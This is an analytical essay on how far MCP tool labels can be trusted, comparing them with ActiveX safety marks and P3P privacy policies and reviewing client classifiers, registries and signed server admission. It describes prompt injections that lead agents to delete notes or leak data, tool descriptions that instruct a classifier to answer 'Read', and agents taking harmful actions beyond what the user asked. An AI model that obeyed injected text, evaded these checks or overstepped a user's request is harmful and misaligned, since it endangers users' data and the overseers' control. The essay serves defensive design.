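Microsoft fixed scriptlet.typelib by removing the mark, which restored Internet Explorer's default of asking the user before loading the control. It put Eyedog on a blocklist by setting a "kill bit", a registry entry that stops the browser from loading a particular control at all. Users couldn't override the kill bit by changing the browser's security settings or undo it by reinstalling the control.

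The workshop report lists 35 main entries for flaws in ActiveX controls, and in 25 of them the control was marked "safe for scripting" when the flaw came to light or was listed. Microsoft is the only named vendor in 16 of those 25. These counts don't give an error rate for the mark, because the list includes only controls with known flaws, and web pages could attack marked controls more easily. Some entries also concern controls that were meant for web pages but contained a bug.

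According to Microsoft's *The Kill-Bit FAQ* (2008), it was "very common" for the company's security bulletins to include kill bits. The blocklist didn't protect users of other programs that ran ActiveX controls without checking it, and a repaired control could still call an old, faulty file if someone put that file back on the computer. Most importantly, someone had to discover each bad control before Microsoft could block it.

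The same kind of mistake was still causing trouble in July 2009, when Microsoft issued a "kill bit" to block a video control that attackers could exploit through a web page. The company had never intended the control for use in a browser, and Microsoft's *Internet Explorer's ActiveX Security Mitigations in Use* concedes that it "should not have been marked as safe". Internet Explorer 6 users had no protection until they received the kill bit.

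Users of Internet Explorer 7 were better off because that version no longer accepted the developer's safety mark as sufficient. It warned the user the first time any control loaded, except for about 60 that Microsoft knew were designed for the web. Microsoft's *Controlling ActiveX in Internet Explorer* explains that this helped with controls whose developers had wrongly marked them safe, and gives the file-compression program WinZip as an example.

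#### Mistakes rather than lies

There is little sign of deceit in this history. The workshop's experts knew of very few deliberately malicious controls and worried much more about attackers misusing legitimate ones. Microsoft had no reason to mislead its customers about its own software.

The mark would have done little against a hostile control. According to Microsoft's *Script and IE Security Part Four*, a control's code had already started to run by the time the browser checked whether the control was safe. A hostile MCP server on the user's own computer is likewise already running code by the time the client reads its labels.

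ActiveX is therefore evidence about careless labels, and it weakens the case for trusting labels from known companies. Microsoft made the browser and many of the faulty controls, so it could inspect the code and correct the labels, the strongest position a client's maker can be in. Even so, in several cases it corrected them only after outsiders had found the flaw.

The comparison with MCP has an important weakness, because "safe for scripting" was a far broader promise than "read-only". To keep that promise, a developer had to foresee every way a hostile page could use the control and leave no exploitable bugs, whereas labeling a tool read-only correctly only requires knowing whether it changes anything. For that reason alone, MCP labels are likely to contain fewer mistakes.

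An attack on an ActiveX control was also simpler, because a web page could call the control directly, while a prompt injection has to get a model to call the tool. In both cases, though, the danger comes from a third party exploiting an honest developer's mistake.

### Privacy labels written for the browser

The incentives in the second precedent are closer to those in MCP. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a 2002 web standard, let websites describe their privacy practices in a form software could read. Its short version, the compact policy, was a string of codes describing how a site used cookies. For example, `TEL` meant that the site might use the data for telemarketing.

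Internet Explorer versions 6 to 8 used these codes to decide which cookies to accept. By default, the browser rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they had no compact policy or if their policy disclosed certain uses of personal data without offering the user a choice. Blocking cookies could break a website, so websites had an immediate incentive to publish an acceptable policy.

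Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used software to check them for nonexistent codes, missing required codes and contradictory codes. They found errors on 11,176 sites, or about 34%. Internet Explorer's default settings left cookies unblocked for 98% of the faulty policies.

The share depends on the counting method, because some companies ran many sites with the same faulty policy. It was about 24% by domain. Both figures are lower bounds on the number of wrong policies, since the software could not detect a well-formed policy that was untrue.

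#### Copied codes

Some of the errors were plainly accidents, such as site owners writing `OPT` for `OTP` or using a code from an early draft of the standard. Others are harder to explain as accidents. Amazon's entire policy was the meaningless code `AMZN`, and Facebook's in 2009 was `HONK`.

Thousands of sites had copied their policies from the web. One faulty string, `CAO PSA OUR`, appeared on 2,756 sites and accounted for nearly a quarter of faulty policies. Leon and colleagues traced it to Microsoft's own support website, which recommended it as a way to satisfy Internet Explorer's filter when the browser mistook part of a site for third-party content, even though the codes didn't describe what the site did.

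An even more common string, on 4,360 sites, came from a blog post that promised it would get cookies past any privacy setting. It was well formed, so none of those sites counted as errors. The researchers examined 30 of them and found that 15 had no written privacy policy. Ten of the other 15 policies mentioned cookies, and none of those ten matched the codes. The researchers picked these sites because they used the copied string, so the result can't be extended to all sites, but it shows that a check for formal errors can miss very inaccurate labels.

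Leon and colleagues conclude that most errors came from site owners who wanted to avoid the filter and didn't consider whether their policy was accurate. Such errors are neither honest slips nor deliberate lies about privacy. A developer who pastes in a string to fix a broken login page may never think of it as a statement to users. The closest equivalent in MCP would be a developer who sets `readOnlyHint` to true on every tool because someone in a forum said it stops the prompts.

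#### Did the reward cause the errors?

The error rate alone doesn't prove that the reward was to blame, since people evidently made many mistakes in P3P without any reward from the browser. P3P also had a full policy, a longer file that Internet Explorer's cookie filter didn't use. An earlier study by Cranor and others, which Leon and colleagues cite, found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 full policies.

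The policies that site owners chose to publish are better evidence. The standard required every compact policy to have a full policy behind it, but only 21% of the sites had both. The owners of the rest had written only the part that affected their cookies. Only 10% of sites with faulty compact policies had a full one, compared with 27% of the others. This fits the explanation that many site owners cared only about the filter.

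Formal obligations did little to help. The P3P standard said that sites "MUST" make compact policy statements in good faith, and regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a policy was a binding statement to consumers. But by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against anyone over a deceptive machine-readable policy. Private certification didn't help either. Of the sites that had both a compact policy and a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe, 34% had errors in the policy, about the same as in the whole sample.

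#### Differences from MCP

The 34% figure can't be used to predict how common errors will be in MCP labels. P3P had dozens of codes with complicated rules for combining them, and the study counted violations of those rules. MCP has four true-or-false fields. A developer can set one to the wrong value, but a client won't accept a misspelled `true` as a valid label.

The two systems also treat incomplete labels differently. Internet Explorer blocked a third-party cookie with no policy but accepted one with a nearly empty policy, because it checked only for unacceptable combinations of codes. MCP's defaults apply to each field separately, so if a developer sets only `idempotentHint` to true, the client should still assume that the tool isn't read-only. A client that applies the defaults properly closes the loophole that `HONK` exploited.

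False MCP labels may also be easier to notice than false privacy policies. Users rarely find out what a website does with their data, but they may well notice that a tool has deleted their notes. Developers usually have less reason to write a false label too, since an approval prompt only delays a tool, while a blocked cookie could stop a site from working. This difference shrinks when an agent runs unattended. Codex refuses a call that needs approval if nobody is there to give it, so a missing label can break a tool as a missing policy could break a website.

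Careless and dishonest labels call for different responses. Leon and colleagues argue that companies would have had a reason to correct malformed policies if Internet Explorer had rejected them, although errors that software can't easily detect might have become more common. Similarly, an MCP client could still ask for approval when a tool named `delete_note` is labeled read-only. This check would catch many careless labels, but a dishonest developer could evade it by renaming the tool.

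## The case for classification by the client

A client that compares a tool's label with its name already assesses the tool itself. It could go further and make its own classification of every tool or call, whether or not the developer supplied a label. One argument for this is that users will blame the client's makers if a deletion goes through without a prompt. Like server developers, the makers want fewer prompts, but they have no reason to favour one outside developer's tool over another's.

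The client also has information that a label can't contain, because a server's developer doesn't have it when setting a label such as `openWorldHint`. Before each call, the client has the user's request and the call's arguments, such as the ID of the note to be deleted or the text a search would send out. It can also learn what counts as "external" for this user. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can list the domains, storage and code repositories they trust.

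Finally, a client can apply one standard to every server. Developers can interpret "open-world" differently, but a client that classifies tools itself uses the same definition for all of them, including tools with no labels.

### Rules on names and verbs

The simplest classifier is a list of words. The client splits a tool's name at underscores and capital letters, then looks for verbs that suggest a change, such as "create", "delete" or "send". If it finds one, it asks the user for approval. If it finds only reading verbs, such as "get", "list" or "search", it runs the call. If it finds neither, it should ask by default.

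On the notes server, `list_notes` and `web_search` run without approval, while `create_note` and `delete_note` need it. Small details of the rule affect which tools need approval. If the client checks only the first word, it finds "web" in `web_search` and asks for approval unnecessarily. If it looks for "delete" anywhere in a name, it also asks about `list_deleted_notes`, which only reads. `sync_notes` contains no verb that the rule recognizes, so the client asks for approval even if the tool only uploads copies.

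Such rules are fast and predictable, and a user can inspect them. They work best for tools the client's makers built themselves. A sample policy in Cline's documentation lists tools by exact name. It approves three that read files, search code or fetch web pages, and requires approval for three that edit files or run commands. Someone would have to extend the lists each time a user installs a new outside server.

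A client's rules can also rely on the server's labels. Docker's agent classifies each call as safe, destructive or unknown. For shell commands it uses its own lists, so `ls` is safe and `rm -rf` is destructive. But it also counts any tool with a read-only label as safe, so its rating of an MCP tool may just repeat the developer's label.

How a client treats tool names it doesn't recognise matters more than how many names it has on its list. In the repositories that Yao and colleagues checked in full, their rule-based program failed to flag 83% of the destructive tools. At that rate, a client that asked for approval only for flagged tools would run most deletions without asking. If the client instead skipped approval only for names it recognised as reads, it would ask about unfamiliar names, though it could still mistake a harmful tool for a read.

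### Language models that classify tools

A language model can classify a tool by its description as well as its name. If the description of `sync_notes` mentions overwriting the originals, a model can classify the tool as a write even though a verb list finds no match in the name. The open-source agent goose has a mode that works this way. The user's own model makes a "best effort" classification of tools as read or write, and goose asks for permission only for writes.

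Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, describe a security framework that includes a similar step. Before any task begins, a model receives each tool's name, description and parameters and returns one of three labels:

- Read, if the tool retrieves information without modifying it;
- Write, if it creates, changes or removes stored data;
- Execute, if it starts an interaction with an outside party.

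The framework uses these labels to count Write and Execute calls together, then compares the total with harmless past runs of similar tasks. When the count exceeds the 95th percentile of those runs, the framework holds the call and tells the agent to reconsider. The labels don't trigger prompts directly. Adding this limit, along with limits on total calls and text processed, cut successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4% on one benchmark but left them at 6.4% on another. Because the three limits worked together, these results don't measure how accurate the labels are.

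*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses five attributes. Three describe the operation's target (local, external or physical), action (read, write or execute) and sensitivity (low, moderate or high). The other two describe whether the result is general or personal, and whether it is trusted or unfiltered. A model proposes the labels, and people correct them.

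*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single five-level scale. Level 1 is for read-only tools without sensitive access, level 2 for minor reversible actions, level 3 for lasting changes or access to sensitive data, level 4 for irreversible actions, and level 5 for large-scale harm. Models assign the level from the tool's name and description alone.

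The table shows the result of applying the published definitions to the notes server by hand. A cell has two values where the definitions allow either.

| Tool | Name rule | Du and colleagues | Ji and colleagues (action, sensitivity) | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | Run | Read | Read, low or high | 1 or 3 |
| `create_note` | Ask | Write | Write, low or high | 2 or 3 |
| `delete_note` | Ask | Write | Write, moderate or high | 2 or 4 |
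| `web_search` | Run | Read or Execute | Read, low | 1 |

Many of the open cases arise because the description leaves out facts. "Remove one note, given its id" doesn't state whether the service keeps deleted notes in a bin, so any label a model gives for reversibility is a guess. The description also doesn't specify whether the notes are shopping lists or medical records. Ji and colleagues instruct their model to rate reading private data as highly sensitive, but the worked example in those instructions, a tool called `read_a_note`, is rated as low sensitivity.

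#### From labels to decisions

A plausible label can still produce a bad decision. One of Ji and colleagues' rules blocks a write of moderate or high sensitivity if it follows from unfiltered external content. This would stop a web page returned by `web_search` from leading the agent to delete a note. But their example classifies the output of `read_a_note` as external and unfiltered too. If `list_notes` had the same labels, the rule would block an ordinary task such as finding old shopping lists with it and then deleting them.

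In their own tests on everyday tasks, Ji and colleagues found two false alarms, both after the agent had used a Wikipedia tool. These were 5.13% of the tasks that needed three or more tools, and simpler tasks had none. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit most of its pages, so the original label was reasonable. The framework can also ask the user instead of blocking, which would suit this case better.

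#### How well do the models agree with people?

Ji and colleagues measured agreement between OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators on 80 tools using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 for the action, the attribute closest to MCP's read-only label, and 0.77 for sensitivity, the lowest of the five attributes. For example, people rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive because it could lead the user to a phishing site, while the model rated its sensitivity as low. The overall kappa of 0.95 is higher than the average of the five scores, 0.89, so the separate scores are a better guide to any one decision.

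Li and colleagues found much less agreement on their five-level scale. They had three AI systems rate 6,108 tools from two collections. In the more varied collection, all three gave the same rating to only 45.7% of tools, and for 16.6% the ratings were at least two levels apart. In the other collection, where descriptions follow a more standard format, all three agreed on 84.4%.

Li and colleagues took the median of close ratings and reviewed the wider disagreements themselves. A human expert then rated 150 of the tools without seeing the results. The expert chose the same level for 60.0% and came within one level for 77.3%, with a weighted kappa of 0.36. About 62% of all the tools have a final rating of 1, so giving every tool a 1 would match the final ratings about as often as the expert did. Most of the large disagreements concerned tools with vague descriptions of access to personal,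 financial or health data, which the expert rated as riskier.

These results support asking a model simple questions, such as whether a tool writes data, rather than asking it to rate the degree of risk. They also weaken the claim that client classification holds all tools to one standard. Goose uses whatever model the user has chosen, so the same tool could need approval on one person's computer and run without it on another's. To treat every tool consistently, a client would have to use the same model and instructions for all users.

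### Language models that check each call

Other clients run a classifier when the agent proposes a call. Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, was the only one of 41 clients and developer toolkits in Yao and colleagues' study to do this by default. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, each call goes through these steps:

1. The client applies the user's own rules, which can block a call, allow it or require a prompt.
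2. It runs edits inside the project folder, along with built-in tools on a fixed list of safe ones.
3. It sends everything else, including MCP calls, to a model that gives a quick decision in about 0.3 seconds.
4. If that decision is to block, the model reviews the call again with more reasoning, which takes about three to five seconds and may reverse the decision.

If the second review also results in a block, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. After three such blocks in a row, the client shows the user a normal approval prompt for the next call.

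For outside tools, this process uses less information than the client has. By default, the classifier receives an MCP tool's name but not its arguments, because they might contain passwords or long private texts. In Qwen Code, the classifier is therefore expected to block most MCP calls unless the user has written a rule to allow them. On the notes server, it might block even `list_notes`. The tool's developer can opt in to sharing the arguments, which again leaves them part of the decision.

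*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including their arguments. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and it removes tool results because prompt injections usually arrive in them. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material back made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

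Suppose the user asks Claude Code to clear out old shopping lists, and the agent proposes `delete_note` with `note_id` "n7". The agent has a `list_notes` result showing that n7 is a shopping list, but the classifier doesn't receive that result, and its inputs don't rule out that n7 is a diary. Anthropic accepts this limitation and gives the example of a job id the user never mentioned. If the tool took a title instead of an id, the classifier could compare it with the request.

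A call's arguments are more informative when the danger is a leak. With the hostile `search_help` tool from the previous section, the private notes would appear in the call, so a per-call classifier could detect them and block the call. A read-only label would not indicate the leak, even if the label were accurate.

#### Published error rates

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of calls. Like Qwen Code's classifier, it makes a quick first decision, then reviews only the calls that this decision would block.

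| Test set | Error | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | Harmful call allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful call allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but lets more harmful calls through. The 17% is the most relevant miss rate for an agent's ordinary mistakes, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

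In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that giving the classifier more context about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository was public, reduced the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. The safety company Apollo Research ran the tests, using artificial attacks.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result, a miss rate of 81%, in a stress test of 128 scenarios where the user's permission was ambiguous. Many of the risky changes never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows edits to project files without checking them. The scenarios were chosen to be difficult, so 81% isn't an estimate for normal use. The test still shows that a client's fixed exemptions can be as serious a problem as its classifier's errors.

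#### Block the call or ask the user?

Clients differ in what they do with a risky call. Claude Code usually returns a refusal to the agent, and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Vibe, a coding agent from Mistral AI, has a mode that asks the user about each call it considers risky. In Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, the classifier chooses between allowing the call, trying another approach and asking the user. Cursor uses the classifier only for calls that aren't on an approved list and can't run in a sandbox.

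The classifier can also fail, for example when the connection drops. Qwen Code then blocks the call, and after two failures in a row it asks the user to approve the next one. Snowflake's coding agent shows its normal approval prompt immediately, according to *Permission modes*. Prompting immediately is better when someone is at the keyboard, because a broken connection is no evidence that the call is harmful.

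### Names and descriptions also come from the server

The main objection to client classification is that it can be circular, because the tool's name, description and parameters come from the same developer as its labels. For example, a client might ignore a read-only label because the developer is untrusted, but then run the tool because the same developer's description reads "Lists the user's notes".

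A hostile developer could give a deletion tool the name and description of `list_notes`, and every method in the notes-server table would classify it as a read. The description could also include an instruction for the classifier to answer "Read".

High agreement between models and people doesn't answer this objection. Ji and colleagues gave their annotators the same descriptions they gave the model, and the annotators in Li and colleagues' study also worked from names and descriptions. The agreement scores therefore measure how consistently people and models interpret a description, and they could agree perfectly even if the description were false.

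Two of the frameworks assume that the problem doesn't arise. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted supplier, and Du and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Du and colleagues also optimised attacks against their own framework on a set of telecom tasks. Up to 15.7% succeeded, and all the successful ones broke the assumption by altering a tool's description. One added a false rounding rule to a billing tool's description, so the agent told the user that a bill of $75.89 was $80.00. Restoring the original descriptions cut the success rate to 1.2%. These attacks misled the agent, not the tool classifier, but they show how much an attacker can do by altering a description that the client trusts.

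The objection is weaker against developers who are careless or just want fewer prompts. Such a developer can falsely label `delete_note` as read-only and the tool will still work, but renaming it `list_notes` would break the product because the agent would call it at the wrong times. These developers therefore have a practical reason to keep names and descriptions roughly accurate. A hostile developer doesn't, because a misleading description may be what gets the agent to call the harmful tool.

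#### Evidence beyond the description

A client can avoid some of this circularity by using other evidence.

| Evidence | When the client can get it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Before installation, if the code is available | What that version of the tool can do |
| Call arguments | Before every call | What data the client would send, and sometimes which item is affected |
| Observed effects | After a call, if the client can inspect the affected system | What that call changed |

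Source code is the best evidence of what a tool does, and models can read it fairly well. Yao and colleagues gave two models the code of 366 tools, and the models agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 89% of them. Two people then checked a sample and agreed with the models' final label for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. The models had been too cautious on the other five. A client could classify tools this way once for each version of a server that runs on the user's computer. It usually can't do so for a remote service, because even if the company publishes its code, the client can't confirm that the service runs the published version.

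The client has the arguments for every call, which its own model generates. For a shell command, the arguments largely determine the effect, because the client runs the command itself. For an MCP tool, they reveal much less. The argument `{"note_id": "n7"}` could go to a tool that reads the note or one that deletes it, and the classifier still has to rely on the name the server gave the tool to tell which. Arguments therefore help most in deciding what may leave the client.

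A client can classify a tool by its observed effects without relying on the developer's description, but it can't observe the effects of the first call in time to decide whether to ask for approval. To test the tool beforehand, it could run a local notes server on a copy of the user's notes, call `list_notes`, and compare the files before and after. It would need to compare the files because the server also writes the tool's result, so the result alone isn't enough evidence. This test would catch a tool that deletes expired notes each time it runs, if the copy contained an expired note, but not one that starts deleting notes next month. For a remote service, the client would need a test account and a separate way to inspect the stored data.

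### Is a fallible classifier better than a missing label?

Every classifier makes two kinds of error, and reducing one often increases the other. False alarms add up over a long task. Suppose Anthropic's classifier checks all 20 calls from the agent that makes 17 reads and three deletions, and its errors are independent. About 1 in 13 such tasks would have a harmless call blocked at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and more than four in five would at the first check's rate of 8.5%.

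False alarms can also hide tools that a task needs. Li and colleagues use their ratings to decide which five tools to show an agent. For tasks that needed a tool at level 3 or above, the five included a suitable one 66.0% of the time when the system ignored risk, but only 39.7% of the time with the learned risk score and the strictest filter. An approval prompt would have been less restrictive, because the user could still have allowed the tool.

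Despite these problems, a classifier can still improve on the alternatives. If a tool has no labels, a client can otherwise ask about every call or run every call. Asking about every call depends on people reading the prompts. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

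The study also suggests that a second, human check would have added little. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. The previous section assumed that a harmful call costs $5,000, a prompt costs $0.05, and 1 in 1,000 calls is harmful. Under those assumptions, asking about every call the classifier allows would prevent an average loss of about $0.03 per call, less than the prompt costs. Asking would be worthwhile only if more than about 1 in 570 calls were harmful.

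Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers also had no data of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

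The main difficulty in applying these results to MCP is that the study used commands whose danger was visible in the text. A call to delete note n7 gives a classifier much less information, and a false tool name misleads it. The 89% figure is therefore probably too high for tools on unknown servers.

How much an error matters also depends on what the client would do without the classifier. If it would run every unlabelled tool without asking, a classifier that recognises `delete_note` as risky adds an approval prompt, and a misleading name leaves the user no worse off. If it would ask about every unlabelled tool, the classifier mainly removes prompts. A hostile developer can then avoid the prompt with a false description, just as they could with a false label, unless the client has checked the code or the tool's effects.

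## The case for classification by a registry or administrator

A client may act on a false description of a tool if it has not checked the tool's code or effects. A registry or administrator can check both once for all users, before anyone installs the server. If 10,000 people want the notes server, one reviewer can spend an hour reading its code and running `list_notes` on a test account, which few users would do themselves.

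The reviewer didn't write the tool, so they lose nothing by recording that it deletes data. They can refuse to list the server until the developer corrects a label, and withdraw the listing if the developer lies.

Stacklok's chief executive, Craig McLuckie, made this case in April 2026 in the company's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*. Stacklok runs a registry that already checks where a server's program came from by fingerprinting the package, looking for signatures, and confirming that the package matches the published source code. McLuckie proposes that reviewers also compare each label with that code. A tool labeled read-only should write to nothing outside itself, and one labeled closed-world should make no network calls outside its domain. Customers could then let read-only tools from verified servers run without approval and keep MCP's cautious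 defaults for all other servers.

Stacklok sells this product, so it benefits if customers believe the checks work. McLuckie calls label checking "the natural next step", yet a question-and-answer section in the same article describes the registry's labels as already verified. The article includes no error rate for such checks.

Other reviewers also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic run server directories and make clients, so they benefit from a large catalogue and from fewer interruptions for users. Outside certification can also fail, as TRUSTe's privacy seals for websites did.

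### Registries, directories and administrators

"Registry" can refer to institutions that do very different amounts of checking. The official MCP registry records what publishers declare, while OpenAI and Anthropic review the servers in their directories. An administrator decides which tools one organisation's staff may use, and on what terms.

#### The official registry

The official registry makes impersonation harder by checking who controls a server's name. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that every name belongs either to a GitHub account or to an internet domain whose ownership the registry has verified.

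An entry in the official registry has a description of at most 100 characters and lists the server's software packages and network addresses. It has no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no field for them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found none in 72,606 version records. A client that trusts every server in the registry is therefore relying on labels that the registry doesn't contain.

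The registry also rarely loses a server. Of the 19,099 servers that Bharti tracked over 89 days, only 133 were missing at the end.

#### OpenAI's and Anthropic's directories

OpenAI and Anthropic both require labels, as the table shows. The details come from OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* and *Plugin guidelines*, and from Anthropic's checklist for developers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
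|---|---|---|
| Required labels | Read-only, destructive and open-world, each set to true or false | Read-only or destructive, whichever applies, and a title |
| Review | Automated scans or manual checks, using a demo account | Automated scan, then a test of each tool for selected servers |
| Label problems | Rejection with feedback, after which the developer can correct the label or appeal | Rejection if labels are missing, and possible removal if a developer doesn't fix a problem |
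| Later changes to tools | Take effect in the directory after automated checks | Take effect when the developer updates the server |

A directory's rules can settle questions that MCP's schema leaves open. Under OpenAI's rules, a tool confined to a private account may count as closed-world even if another company hosts the account, whereas Outreach labels such tools open-world. OpenAI also counts sending a message that can't be recalled as destructive, so a tool that emails the whole company needs that label, although the email is arguably additive under MCP's schema. Anthropic asks for the destructive label on tools that "modify or delete data", which leaves it unclear whether `create_note` needs the label, since it only adds a note.

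A directory can also require developers to redesign a tool that is hard to label. Anthropic rejects a general `api_request` tool that can both read and write, and tells the developer to split it. A single label is then more likely to describe each tool accurately.

Reviewers catch some wrong labels. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim describes a rejection from OpenAI for labels that didn't appear to match a tool's behaviour. The developer thought the cause was a tool labelled read-only that created a session on the company's server. There is little published evidence on how often reviewers catch such errors. In April 2026, Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributed 30% of rejections to missing labels, but software can spot a missing label without knowing what the tool does.

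Neither company lists source code among what a developer must submit for a remote server, so their reviews differ from the one McLuckie proposes. Reviewers can call `list_notes` on a demo account and look for changes, but they can't check the code for a deletion that happens only under certain conditions.

Anthropic's directory has two levels of review. A server that passes the automated scan gets a "Community" label. Anthropic may select especially useful servers for "Verified" review, in which people test each tool. Anthropic warns that even Verified review "isn't a security audit". The level doesn't affect how tools run. In Claude, a read-only tool can run without a prompt for each call, so a developer's read-only label can remove prompts for a Community server whose tools no reviewer has tested.

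#### Administrators

An administrator knows whether a notes server will hold shopping lists or patient records, which the people who run a public directory can't know. According to Anthropic's training material, an organisation's owner can set a server's write and delete tools in Claude to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". The owner can also limit a server to certain groups of staff.

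Cassidy, a platform for building AI agents, lets an administrator set a minimum approval requirement for the whole organisation. Another setting keeps every newly added action switched off until someone reviews it. This protects users from unexpected new tools, but not from changes to existing ones.

Such controls are only as reliable as the information they use. An administrator can require approval for `delete_note` by name without relying on its label, but one who allows all "read" tools relies on whoever sorted them. If the client sorted them by the developer's labels, a deletion tool falsely labelled read-only would be allowed.

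### Attested tool-server admission

A client also needs a way to confirm that a server is the one a reviewer or administrator approved. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that does this with digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Metere's company, Enclawed, ships the system in its own products.

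The process works as follows:

1. The server's operator writes a short document with the server's identity, publisher and version, and the highest sensitivity of data it may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted". The document can also list the web hosts where it is valid.
2. The holder of a key that the client accepts signs the document, and the operator publishes it at a standard address on the server.
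3. Before using a tool, the client downloads the document and confirms that it describes an MCP server and has a signature.
4. The client looks up the signing key in its own locked list. It checks that the key hasn't expired and that its holder may approve servers at the stated sensitivity level.
5. The client verifies the signature, then checks that the level is high enough for the task and that the server's host is on the document's list, if there is one.
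6. The client compares the requested tool with a separate list of tools that the administrator permits on that server. It refuses any other tool before sending anything.

If a check fails, Enclawed's stricter version blocks the connection, while the open version warns and lets the client decide. Both record the decision in a log that is hard to alter without detection.

Suppose a company approves the notes server for internal data and permits only `list_notes` and `create_note`. A prompt injection might cause the model to call `delete_note`, but the client would block the call, whatever label the developer had given the tool. If the signed document named the genuine host, an impostor also couldn't reuse it on another website.

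The signature proves that the key's holder approved that exact document. It doesn't prove that `list_notes` only reads, because the signed fields include no tool definitions, labels or code. Adding the labels to the document would show who vouched for them, but a reviewer can still sign a mistaken label. Metere accepts that the system can't stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools.

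Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different tool names designed to get past the list of permitted tools, along with 14,378 forged documents. The client rejected all of them. These results support the client's checks on names and signatures, but they aren't evidence that an approved server behaves as promised. Public servers don't yet publish genuine versions of these documents. For Google's Gmail server, Enclawed relies on its own signed extension instead.

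### Changes after review

Even an accurate review describes a server only as it was when reviewed. Suppose a reviewer confirms on 1 March that `list_notes` is read-only, and on 1 April the developer makes it delete expired notes. The read-only label is then wrong, even though nobody has edited it.

Kraishan looked for more visible changes across the official registry, in a census of all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026, with records going back to September 2025. Of those servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and network addresses with those of the previous version, and counted a change as "silent" if the server kept its identifiers while its description or destination changed.

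| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Silent change | About 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, so about nine in ten servers with a silent change had rewritten their description at least once. Some of those edits may only have corrected a typo. The 370 moves to a different host are more worrying, because a client may now be sending data to a machine that no reviewer has examined. Kraishan expects most were routine migrations, but clients cannot tell from the registry whether a move was a migration or a takeover.

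Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's security scan. This suggests that reviewers could use silent changes to decide which servers to examine first. It doesn't show that the changes caused the problems, since careless developers may produce both.

Most registry entries are fairly stable over shorter periods. In Bharti's study, 75.2% of the servers with enough observations did not change in 89 days. About 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and only 3.3% had a new description. Kraishan's higher figures cover a longer period and leave out servers with a single version.

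New servers change most often. In one group that Bharti followed from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A reviewer who approves a server on its first day should therefore review it again soon.

Neither study measures how often labels become false, because the official registry has no tool definitions to compare. Either a tool or its registry entry can change without the other changing.

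#### How the directories handle changes

OpenAI used to keep the tool definitions it had reviewed until the developer submitted a new version. In August 2026, the developer jbrodriguez reported in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* that a small edit to a tool's description wasn't reaching users. OpenAI now fetches each server's definitions periodically. If a definition has changed, users keep the old one until the new one passes automated checks.

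Anthropic lets developers change a listed server's tools without resubmitting the server. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* stated there was "no scheduled re-review". The December version no longer includes that statement, and Anthropic promises "ongoing reviews" in its directory policy but gives no timetable.

#### Pinning a definition

A client can detect a changed definition by pinning the one a reviewer approved. The reviewer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's name, description, input schema and labels. The client recomputes the hash each time it fetches the tool list. It uses the approved labels if the hashes match, and otherwise returns to MCP's cautious defaults until someone reviews the new definition.

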